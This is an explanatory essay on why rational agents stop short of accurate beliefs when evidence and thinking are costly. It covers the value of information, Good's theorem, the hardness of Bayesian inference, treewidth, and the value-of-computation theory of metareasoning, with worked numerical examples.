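# Why rational agents stop short of accurate beliefs when thinking and information cost something

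## What it means for an agent to pay for accuracy

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions by how well their results serve its goals, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. To choose well, it needs a world model, which is whatever in the agent lets it predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. The model's accuracy is how close the agent's probabilities and predictions are to the truth. Collecting evidence, working out what it implies and storing the result all use money, energy, memory or time that the agent could have spent on its goals. An agent that takes this into account will often serve its goals best with a world model it knows to be rough. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have each built theories of how rough that model should be. These theories are also relevant to AI systems,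 because every step of computation uses resources.

Suppose a bet pays 100 if an agent correctly names which of two states the world is in, and nothing otherwise. The agent gives the first state probability 0.6, so if it must answer now, it names that state and can expect 60. Now suppose it can first run a test that points to the true state 80% of the time, whichever state that is. It should then name the state the test points to, and it can expect 80. The test is therefore worth 20 to this agent. If the test costs 25, the agent should refuse it, because buying it would leave an expected 55, compared with 60 for answering immediately. The agent keeps its belief at 0.6 even though the test would make its answer more likely to be correct.

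### The value of information

Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. On the standard account, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. If the payoffs in the bet are utilities, naming the first state has expected utility 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

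Bayes' rule governs how the probabilities move when evidence E arrives about a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The test points to the first state with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. When it does, the probability of the first state rises from 0.6 to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86. When it points to the second state, the probability of that state rises from 0.4 to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73.

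The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a piece of evidence instead of before, not counting the cost of the evidence. Evidence has value only if it could change what the agent does. A test that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing in this bet, because a result against the first state would lower that state's probability only to about 0.55, and the agent would still name it. The test is worth paying for only if it is right more than 60% of the time.

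In the usual set-up, which *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) lays out, the agent measures the cost of an experiment in the same units as utility and chooses the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting that cost. At a price of 15, the agent in the bet buys the test and can expect to end with 65. It should then stop, even if it could buy a second, independent run at the same price. If the first run pointed to the first state, one contrary result would not change the agent's answer, so another run alone is worth nothing. If the first run pointed to the second state, another is worth about 7, which is less than it costs. Longer series of runs are not worth the price either. The agent therefore stops with a probability of 0.86 or 0.73 that its answer is right, depending on the test result.

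### Good's theorem

If the test were free, the agent could not expect to lose by running it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule, and raises it unless a single action would be best however the evidence turned out.

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, as Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Ayer was attacking the view that probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view, the statement that a horse will win has one probability relative to the name of its jockey and another relative to a full file on the race, and both are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer to bet on the fuller file. Good replied that people who do so do better in expectation. Frank Ramsey had earlier sketched a version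 of this argument in two unpublished manuscript pages from the 1920s, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had proved a form of the theorem in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

The proof is short enough to carry out on the bet. The table splits each expected payoff by what the test might show.

| Answer the agent gives | Test points to first state | Test points to second state | Total |
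|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first state | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Always the second state | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Whichever the test points to | 48 | 32 | 80 |

An agent that answers without looking has to pick one of the top two rows and take both of its entries. An agent that looks can take the larger entry in each column. Adding up the column maxima can never give less than the best single row, however many actions and results there are. If f(j, k) is what action j contributes under result k, then

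Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

and this inequality is the heart of the proof. The gain holds on average only. In 12% of cases the test steers the agent away from a correct answer it would have given unaided; in 32% it rescues the agent from a wrong one.

Ramsey drew the same fact as a curve, which Skyrms reproduces in *The Value of Knowledge*. The curve plots the expected payoff of the best answer against the probability of the first state. For the bet, it is a V with a height of 100 at either end and 50 in the middle. The test moves the agent's probability for the first state from 0.6 to either 0.86 or 0.27, and the average of these two, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.6. Because the curve bends upward, the weighted average of its heights at the two new probabilities is above its height at 0.6. Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds for any change of mind, even one that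 comes from pure thought, as long as the agent trusts the process in advance, meaning that its present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) describes this condition as a Bayesian agent trusting a better-informed version of itself.

The theorem needs three conditions. First, looking must cost nothing, which Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* excludes costs in time and missed opportunities as well as money. Second, the agent must update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action, and must know beforehand that it will do both. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then picks the worst option available, and so has good reason to avoid learning anything. Third, looking must change nothing but the agent's beliefs. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott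 and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is.

Philosophers have found stranger cases, where even free evidence does harm. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with sixty positions and no markings, which an observer can read only to within one position. The observer can bet that the hand points to an odd number or that it points to an even number, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of the three are even, so the observer buys the losing bet, and the same happens from every other position. A person who foresees this should refuse a free look. The case depends on the disputed claim that people can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly which evidence they received. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee that free evidence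 is worth having can also fail in games, where an agent's actions may bear on how likely the states are. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the guarantee does not carry over to agents whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers. According to Bayesian lore, as Wheeler describes it, every apparent exception hides some cost of learning, but the clock is hard to explain that way because the glance is free. These are all special cases, whereas the guarantee's condition that looking is free is almost never met.

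### The costs that the theorem leaves out

The most obvious thing accuracy requires is data, and the amount needed tends to climb steeply with the accuracy an agent wants. MacKay (2003), a textbook on information theory, gives the example of a disk drive that corrupts one stored bit in ten. Writing each bit three times and taking the majority cuts the error to about 3%. Reducing the error to one in a thousand trillion by the same method takes about sixty drives in place of one.

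Processing information is a separate cost, because an agent can hold all the relevant evidence and still not know what follows from it. Savage's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes, is a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, and expected utility theory requires an agent to act on everything its knowledge implies, so the person ought to compute the digit even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage thought this absurd, and suspected that any attempt to build the cost of thinking into the theory would end in paradox. Later work evaluates each further step of thought by its value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the step.

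Agents can often save one resource by using more of another. A designer can replace MacKay's sixty drives with two, provided the drives are large, by using a cleverer code instead of simple repetition. This takes less hardware but more computation to encode and decode the data.

Evidence an agent already has can still take resources to store and look up. Good treated past evidence as a record, and looking something up in it as one more observation, which the agent should make "provided that the cost is negligible". That cost may not be negligible for a large record. An agent also has to hold its world model in memory and search it each time it acts.

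Thinking also takes time, during which the world keeps changing. An essay published by Edge gives the example of someone deciding whether to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a correct conclusion is useless if it takes more than a few seconds to reach. Unlike the other costs, delay can destroy the payoff the agent was thinking about.

### Counting information in bits

To put a general price on accuracy, theorists need a measure of how much an agent has learned that does not depend on any particular bet. The usual choice is mutual information: how much one variable tells you about another on average, in bits. It is the drop in uncertainty that comes from seeing one of them. A fair coin that nobody has looked at carries one bit of uncertainty. Take a signal that reports the coin correctly 90% of the time. The uncertainty left after seeing the signal is

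0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

so the signal carries about 0.53 bits, which is the figure MacKay gets for the faulty disk drive. A signal that is wrong only one time in ten thus delivers little more than half of what there is to know.

The number of bits a test provides is a poor guide to its value in any single decision. The test that is right 55% of the time provides just under 0.01 bits about the state and is worth nothing in the bet. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. In a version with round numbers, an agent must guess two hidden coins. The first is fair, and a wrong guess loses 1. The second comes up heads nine times in ten, and a wrong guess loses 100. Revealing the fair coin yields a full bit and saves 0.5 on average, while revealing the biased coin yields 0.47 bits and saves 10. An agent that always sought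 the most information would reveal the fair coin and save less. Economists still find it useful to assume that each unit of information has a cost. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) notes that an agent facing such a cost may leave some uncertainty unresolved because learning more would not be worth it.

### Simon, and the difference between stopping short and going wrong

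Economic theory in the 1950s mostly assumed these costs away. Its "economic man" knew the relevant facts, had settled preferences and could compute the best option. Herbert Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, drafted an alternative for organisms with limited computing ability. He published it in 1955 and named the programme bounded rationality in 1957. In the paper, agents look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one, a strategy now called satisficing. Simon applied this to chess, where eight further moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking only for clearly winning lines, he cut the number to examine to fewer than a hundred.

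Simon also wrote that when information is costly to gather, how much to gather becomes part of the decision. Many economists built on this by treating bounded rationality as ordinary maximizing with the costs included, as in the bet above. Simon doubted this approach because, he argued, an organism does not generally know what its information will cost or how to weigh that cost against the payoff. He gave the example of someone selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer as it comes. The best acceptance price for today depends on the probabilities of all the offers that may come later, which the seller almost never knows. Real sellers start with a high price and adjust it as they see the offers. Working out whether a test is worth its cost can also cost more than the test itself. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) supports Simon's doubts by showing that, in decisions with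 several stages, computing the value of perfect information is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

An agent can stop short of the truth without making an error. The agent that stays at a probability of 0.6 for the first state will name the wrong state four times in ten, but 0.6 is the right probability given its evidence, and naming the first state is the right choice given that probability. It would be making an error if it held 0.9 on the same evidence, named the second state, or turned down the test at a price of 5. It would also be making an error if it paid 25 for the test, because it would be 5 worse off despite having more accurate beliefs.

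The line is harder to draw when the agent has left a computation undone. Someone who gives each possible value of Savage's digit of π a probability of one in ten is breaking the laws of probability, because mathematics allows the digit only one value. Thorstad (2024), in *Inquiry Under Bounds*, takes up Simon's view that a theory of rationality should ask first how an agent ought to inquire, and only then what it ought to believe. A companion post, *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)*, concludes that agents could have avoided many irrational beliefs only by inquiring irrationally, and that the fault then lies in the belief and not in the agent. That seems right about the digit of π, but it also makes the theory easy to abuse, since one can excuse almost any blunder by assuming a large enough cost of thinking. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1969 that nobody could settle how rational people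 are without a detailed analysis of what it costs them to evaluate their options. A record of wrong answers is not enough, because an agent that stopped thinking at the right point can make the same errors as one that reasoned badly.

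## Why exact Bayesian inference is out of reach

How much an agent should think depends on how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem. Bayes' rule took little computation in the bet because its denominator, P(E), is a sum over every state of the world that could have produced the evidence, and the bet had only two states. Most questions involve far more. A doctor might consider 30 facts about a patient, each true or false, such as whether the patient smokes or has a fever. These facts can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or just over a billion. The joint distribution lists every combination with its probability. An agent that had this list could answer any question about these facts by adding up the right entries, but the list doubles in length with every fact added. For 300 facts it would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

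### Short descriptions, hard questions

A Bayesian network, or belief network, shortens the list by recording only which variables depend directly on which. It is a diagram with an arrow running into each variable from the variables it depends on, which are its parents. Each variable also has a small table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete combination is the product of one number from each table:

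P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

If none of the doctor's 30 variables has more than three parents, each variable's table needs at most eight numbers, so 240 numbers can replace a billion.

The probability of any one variable is still a sum over all the values that the unobserved variables might take. Sometimes there is a shortcut. To show why there may not always be one, course notes from the University of Illinois turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values for W, X, Y and Z that satisfy

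(X or Y or Z) and (X or not Y or not Z) and (X or W or Y)

The network has a node for each of the four variables and a node for each bracketed clause. A clause's table contains only ones and zeros, because the values of its variables settle whether it is true. Further nodes combine the clauses into a final node, which is true exactly when the whole formula is. Each variable is true with probability one half, so all 16 settings are equally likely. The formula holds in all eight settings with X true and in three with X false, so the final node is true with probability 11/16. Computing that probability therefore gives the number of solutions to the puzzle, and any probability above zero means that a solution exists.

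With four variables, it is easy to check every setting by hand, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰ settings. No known method is fast on every puzzle of this kind.

### What Cooper and Roth proved

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. The puzzle, whose general form is called 3-SAT, is in NP because we can check a setting by reading through the clauses. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT and thousands of other problems are NP-hard, and nobody has found a fast method for any of them. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described as still unsolved at the end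 of November 2026. Most theorists think no such method exists.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The reason is essentially the encoding above, which means that a fast method for every network would also solve every puzzle quickly (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). Cooper measured the size of a problem by the total size of the network's tables, so the difficulty does not come from a long problem description. The theorem rests on no unproved assumption, but the conclusion that no fast method exists depends on P and NP being different.

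In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993; journal version 1996), Roth linked inference to counting the solutions of a formula. This counting problem belongs to a class called #P (pronounced "sharp P"), which theorists believe to be much harder than NP. Roth proved that counting stays intractable even for formulas so restricted that finding one solution is trivial, such as those that contain no "not". Setting every variable to true always satisfies a formula like (A or B) and (B or C) and (C or D), yet no known method quickly counts the solutions of every large formula of this type. An agent may therefore see at once that something is possible and still be unable to work out how probable it is.

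### Why approximation does not remove the problem

An agent rarely needs a probability to many decimal places, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that estimating one is also NP-hard. They considered estimates guaranteed to fall within a fixed distance of the true probability (an absolute guarantee) or within a fixed ratio of it (a relative guarantee).

A guarantee on relative error is hard to provide because it distinguishes zero from any positive probability, and so shows whether a puzzle has a solution. A guarantee on absolute error is also hard to provide. If a method could always estimate a conditional probability to within 0.49, we could use it to solve a puzzle one variable at a time. For each variable X, we would estimate the probability that X is true given that the whole formula is true and that earlier variables have the values already chosen. If X is true in every remaining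 solution, the probability is 1 and the estimate is at least 0.51. If X is false in every remaining solution, the estimate is at most 0.49. If there are solutions of both kinds, either value of X will do. Setting X to true if the estimate is above one half, and to false otherwise, therefore never rules out the last solution. Once every variable has a value, the result is easy to check, and if it fails, the puzzle had no solution.

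By this argument, guaranteeing any error below 0.5 is NP-hard. The textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* gives the same limit. An agent can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 without any computation by always answering "one half".

Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either. A program can estimate the 11/16 in the small puzzle by trying random settings and counting how many satisfy the formula. But to estimate the probability of X given that the formula is true, it has to discard every setting that doesn't satisfy the formula. If only one setting in 2¹⁰⁰ does, the program will almost certainly never find one. Dagum and Luby proved that no fast randomised method can give either guarantee with high probability, unless every NP problem has a fast randomised method that finds a solution at least half the time when one exists and never reports one when none does. Theorists think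 this is very unlikely. Neural networks trained to estimate probabilities directly have a similar limit. If networks of manageable size could meet such a guarantee on every case, circuits of manageable size could solve every NP problem.

Other relaxations of the problem also help less than one might hope. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, argue that the only class of relaxations that provably makes counting easier is estimates that usually fall within a fixed ratio of the true count. Even that proof assumes a machine that can answer any NP question in one step.

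These theorems matter to cognitive scientists, many of whom model perception, language learning and motor control as Bayesian inference. When critics object that brains could not perform the computations, the modellers often answer that brains approximate them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this is not enough. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, the set of true-or-false values for the hypotheses that is most probable given the observations. Finding it exactly is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, whatever threshold between 0 and 1 is chosen.

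Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij accept that the modellers' approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well. They argue that the algorithms succeed on inputs that make the computation tractable, while the theory they are meant to implement covers all inputs. In their view, a modeller should say which restrictions on the inputs make the task tractable, and prove that they do. That is a fair demand to make of a scientific theory, but an agent whose problems are easy can do well without knowing why they are easy.

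### Structure that makes inference cheap

If the chance of rain on each of 100 days depends only on the weather the day before, the joint distribution has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, but an agent can find the chance of rain on the last day by updating a single probability day by day. If it rains on day 1, and rain follows a rainy day with probability 0.7 and a dry day with probability 0.2, the chance of rain is 0.7 on day 2 and 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55 on day 3. Reaching day 100 takes about a hundred such steps. This works because once the agent has the probability for the latest day, the earlier days make no further difference to the forecast.

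Treewidth measures how far a network is from this simple case. Roughly, it is the number of variables an agent must keep track of together as it works through the network. To define it, we link every pair of parents that share a child and ignore the direction of the arrows. We then cover the variables with overlapping groups, arranged as a tree, so that any two linked variables appear together in some group and the groups containing any given variable are connected in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes the largest group as small as possible. In the weather model the groups are pairs of neighbouring days, so the treewidth is 1.

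Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) explain in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the standard exact method takes time exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network. For 100 true-or-false variables and treewidth w, the method's tables have roughly 100 × 2^(w+1) entries in total.

| Treewidth | Table entries | Time at a billion entries per second |
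|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | less than a microsecond |
| 10 | about 205,000 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 30 | about 2 × 10¹¹ | under 4 minutes |
| 60 | about 2 × 10²⁰ | about 7,300 years |

A computer twice as fast can handle a treewidth only one higher in the same time. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) lists bounded treewidth and a limit on the number of values each variable can take as the conditions that make exact inference tractable. People who build networks often give each variable few parents to keep the treewidth down. This helps but doesn't guarantee a low treewidth. No node in the puzzle network needs more than three parents, yet large puzzles can still have a high treewidth.

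Inference can also be manageable when a network's probabilities are moderate. In 1997 Dagum and Luby published a fast randomised method, with a relative guarantee, for networks without extreme probabilities. Huggins describes this condition as a limit on how much a variable's parents can change the probability of any of its values. If a patient's chance of a headache ranges from 2% to 6% depending on the other facts, the largest ratio is 3, which is small enough to cause no difficulty. A clause in the puzzle network has a probability of 0 or 1 given its parents, so the ratio has no limit. Noisy relationships between variables thus make inference easier, while near-certain rules allow the network to encode a hard puzzle.

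### The fall of the exponential time hypothesis

The 2010 paper on treewidth also argued, conversely, that no algorithm can be fast on arbitrary networks unless their treewidth is small. Its proof assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic followed with its own. By late November there was a simpler refutation, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes. OpenAI's algorithm also counts solutions, so it applies directly to inference. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For n variables, the main factor is 2 raised to a constant times

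n × log log n / √(log n)

Exhaustive search takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables. The new exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. With a million variables, it is about 97% of n, taking logarithms to base 2 and setting the constant to 1. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large.

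The refutation removes the support for the claim that small treewidth is necessary. The theorems of Cooper, Roth, and Dagum and Luby still hold, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far slower than any fixed power of n. But the refutation gives some reason to be less confident in the remaining conjectures, since researchers had built many other hardness results on this one. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*, treat a solution to P versus NP as a possibility with serious consequences for encryption, but they report only rumours, not a proof.

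### What worst-case results mean for a capable agent

A hardness theorem of this kind describes the worst case, so a single family of hard networks is enough to make it true. Assuming P and NP differ, it rules out a general method that is both fast and reliably accurate. It does not show that typical problems are hard. An agent could still predict the weather, diagnose patients and plan journeys extremely well, since the problems it meets may have low treewidth or plenty of noise.

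Success on familiar problems is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, though, because the structure that made the old problems easy may be missing from the new ones. Opponents can also remove that structure on purpose. Cryptographers, for example, design modern ciphers so that recovering a message without the key is hard in typical cases, not just rare ones.

When a problem has no helpful structure, an agent can leave out some of the links between variables, which lowers the treewidth and lets it compute exact answers from a model it knows to be wrong, or it can keep the fuller model and estimate the answers. Either way, its probabilities may differ from what its evidence implies, like those of the person betting on a digit of π. The agent in the earlier bet was inaccurate in a different way, because its 0.6 was exactly right given what it had seen. Error from approximation is also harder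 to put a value on, because an agent generally cannot find out how large the error is without doing much of the work it was trying to avoid.

### Ideal reasoners that no machine can run

So far the agent has been given a network and only had to calculate. An ideal reasoner would also have to work out which model of the world is right. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal reasoner that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing its observations. It predicts by averaging the predictions of the programs whose output matches the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight.

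No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, however much time it has. Combining the programs' predictions would require knowing which programs will eventually produce matching output and which will run forever without doing so. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and the same obstacle applies here. A computer can get closer to Solomonoff's predictions by running more programs for longer, but it has no general way to tell how far off it is. Even a proof that P equals NP would not change this, because Turing's result holds however fast the computer is.

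## The value of a computation and when to stop thinking

Exact answers are often out of reach, so an agent has to decide what to think about and when to stop, which researchers call metareasoning. The agent can decide by weighing the value of each computation against its cost. If a bet on Savage's digit of π pays 100, computing the digit raises the expected payoff from 10 to 100, so the agent should guess if the computation would cost more than 90. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, proposed in 1968 that chess programs should control their search in this way.

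### Russell and Wefald's account

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Schut and Wooldridge explain the theory in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*. At any moment the agent has a default action, the one that currently looks best, and it can either take that action or run a computation first. The computation takes time and changes nothing in the outside world, so it helps only if it leads the agent to replace the default with something better. In one example, a chief executive who intends to cut spending could first run a week-long simulation of closing factories instead. If closing them then looks better, the value of the simulation is the value of closing them in a week minus the value of cutting spending today.

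The agent doesn't know exactly how good each action is, so it works with estimates. Let uᵢ be its estimate for action i after a computation S, and let u_d be its new estimate for the default action. The value of the computation is

VOC(S) = E[maxᵢ uᵢ] − E[u_d] − (cost of the time S takes)

where E is an average over the results that S might produce. The agent can learn how likely those results are from records of similar computations. It should keep running whichever computation has the highest value, as long as that value is above zero, and then take the action that looks best.

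Suppose the default is worth 50 and an alternative looks worth 40. Analysing the alternative has one chance in four of raising its estimate to 60, one in four of lowering it to 20, and otherwise leaves it at 40. Only the rise to 60 would change the agent's choice, and it would gain 10. The analysis is therefore worth 2.5 before its cost, and the agent should skip it if the time costs more than that. When the new estimate x can take any value, and b is the value of the default, the expected gain is

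∫ (x − b) p(x) dx, taken over all x above b

which is the form that Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, uses for game-playing programs. A step of thought is worth most when it could move an estimate a long way and the option is already close to the best one.

Under the theory, an agent must assign probabilities to the results of its own calculations, as Savage's bettor does when guessing the digit. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) objects that the estimates in an early program by Russell and Wefald could not obey the standard axioms of probability and utility. The objection matters for the theory's foundations, but a program can still make better choices with imperfect estimates than with none.

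### Looking one step ahead

A computation that doesn't settle which action to take may still make a later computation worth running. To value it fully, the agent would have to consider every sequence of computations that could follow, and these sequences may have no maximum length. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by valuing each computation as though the agent had to act immediately afterwards. They called this the single-step assumption, and later authors call an agent that relies on it myopic.

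Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the assumption is "untenable in general", but a program that relied on it played the board game Othello well. It soundly beat alpha-beta search, a standard method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice, when both programs judged positions in the same way. Russell then refined the program so that it could assess the value of examining a single reply to a move instead of all the replies. The refined program won six games to two against alpha-beta searching six moves deep, and it examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, and the position counts leave out the time the program spent deciding which positions to examine, although a sixtyfold difference leaves a lot of room for that overhead.

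The shortcut fails when several steps together would change the decision but no single step could. An example with random samples shows how badly it can fail and why very little thought is often enough.

### Deciding from a few samples

In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) consider a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel. The driver imagines one way the traffic might be, based on what they know about the roads, and notes which route would be faster. Each imagined case is a sample. After k samples, the driver takes the route that was faster in more of them.

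Let p be the probability that option A is the right one, and q the probability that most of the samples favour A. The agent is then right with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The agent does not know p, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With one sample, q equals p, and the average of p² + (1 − p)² over all values of p is 2/3. The table gives the averages for other numbers of samples.

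| Samples | Chance of being right | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.014 |
| Unlimited | 0.750 | 0.036 |

Even an agent that knew p exactly would be right only 75% of the time, so a single sample gives two-thirds of the accuracy that sampling could add.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and each sample costs c. Taking one sample is better than guessing if c is below 1/6. Going from one sample to three raises the chance of being right by 1/30, which covers the cost of the two extra samples only if c is below 1/60. An agent that must fix the number of samples in advance should therefore take one if c is between 1/60 and 1/6. If c is 1/20, for instance, its expected payoff after sampling costs is 0.617 with one sample, 0.55 with three and 0.5 with none. One sample gives a very poor estimate of p, since the true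 value could still be almost anything, but the extra samples needed to improve it would cost more than they added to the expected payoff.

Vul and colleagues count the time an agent spends sampling, because an agent that samples less can make more decisions. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one wins, one sample per decision is best as long as acting on the decision takes less than about nine times as long as drawing a sample. Their model assumes that the agent can draw samples in exact proportion to the probabilities its evidence supports. For hard problems this can be as intractable as exact inference, so a real agent's samples may take a lot of computation and also be biased.

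Now suppose the agent can decide after each sample whether to take another. If its first sample favours A, a second can't give it a reason to switch, because the second either agrees with the first or produces a tie, and in a tie A is no worse than the alternative. A myopic agent, which looks only one sample ahead, therefore gives the second sample no value and stops after one, even if each sample reduces its payoff by only a millionth of a unit.

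The agent would do better to plan two samples ahead. The second sample has a one in three chance of producing a tie, and a third sample would then raise the chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.6. On average, this plan raises the chance of being right by 1/30 and uses 4/3 extra samples, so it is worthwhile whenever c is below 1/40. The myopic agent stops too soon at those values of c, but one sample remains the best choice when c is between 1/40 and 1/6. Vul and colleagues tested two rules that let an agent stop early and found that the best versions used about as many samples as the best plan with a fixed number.

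### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, drop the single-step assumption by treating thought as a sequential decision problem, like a game in which each move affects the next. The agent's position in this game is its belief state, meaning everything its computations have told it so far. In the sampling example, this is just the number of samples for and against A. In each belief state b the agent can stop and act, or pay c for another computation and move to a new belief state b′. The value of a belief state is whichever of these is better:

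V(b) = max { value of the best action given b, −c + E[V(b′)] }

where the agent picks the computation that makes the second term largest. Because V appears on both sides, a computation gets credit for the later computations it makes worthwhile.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic rule has the agent keep thinking, the best policy does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. They also proposed a compromise, the blinkered policy, under which the agent plans any number of computations ahead but only about one option at a time. In simulated choices among 25 options with unknown success rates, the blinkered policy did best of the several they compared when the score included a penalty for each sample. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice.

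Their theory also applies to Go. Go programs of that period chose a move by playing out thousands of partly random games from the current position. Many chose which moves to try with a rule designed to limit a gambler's losses on a row of slot machines. But simulating a poor move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and the gambler's rule has no way of deciding when to stop. Hay and colleagues modified a strong Go program to choose simulations by their estimated value and to save unused ones for later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against the original. They used the new rule only to choose among immediate moves and kept the gambler's rule for positions further ahead. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* criticises the formalism for this limit.

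Under the best policy, the total cost of computation can sometimes exceed the value of perfect information. This can't happen on average, because the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a computation, but it can happen in a single run. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulation of the uncertain option costs 0.005. The best policy is to simulate until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. Starting from a tie, the next two results cancel out with probability 4/9, which returns the agent to the beliefs it had before. If continuing was right then, it is still right, whatever the earlier simulations cost. Knowing the true success rate would be worth only 0.083, but about one run in 660 costs more than that.

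Adding an option can also change which of the other options is worth investigating first. In another of their examples, option 1 is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and each value is equally likely. Finding out either option's value costs 0.2. If these are the only options, the agent should investigate option 1. Investigating option 2 alone wouldn't change the agent's choice, because even option 2's lower value is better than option 1's average of 0. If there is also a third option worth exactly 1, the agent should investigate option 2 first, because it could take the third option if option 2 turned out to be worth only 0.25.

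### Whether people think this way

In *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) based a method for psychology on the value of computation. A researcher assumes a set of mental operations and a cost for each, works out which sequence of operations has the highest value, and compares that sequence with what people do.

Vul and colleagues use sampling to explain a puzzle in earlier experiments. When people were asked how long a cake will bake in total, given that it has been in the oven for 45 minutes, their median answer was close to the one Bayes' rule recommends. But individual answers varied about as much as real baking times do, as if each person had thought of one or two cakes and answered from those.

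If people do sample, they should draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this with 25 earlier studies of probability matching, the habit of predicting an outcome as often as it occurs. If a light is red 70% of the time, guessing red on 70% of trials is right 58% of the time, while always guessing red is right 70% of the time. A person who draws a single sample for each guess should match in this way. In studies where matching lost people more money, they behaved as though they drew more samples (a correlation of 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81). This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the studies differed in many ways and the researchers calculated both the stakes and the number of samples partly from the probability of the likelier outcome, which may have created some of the correlation.

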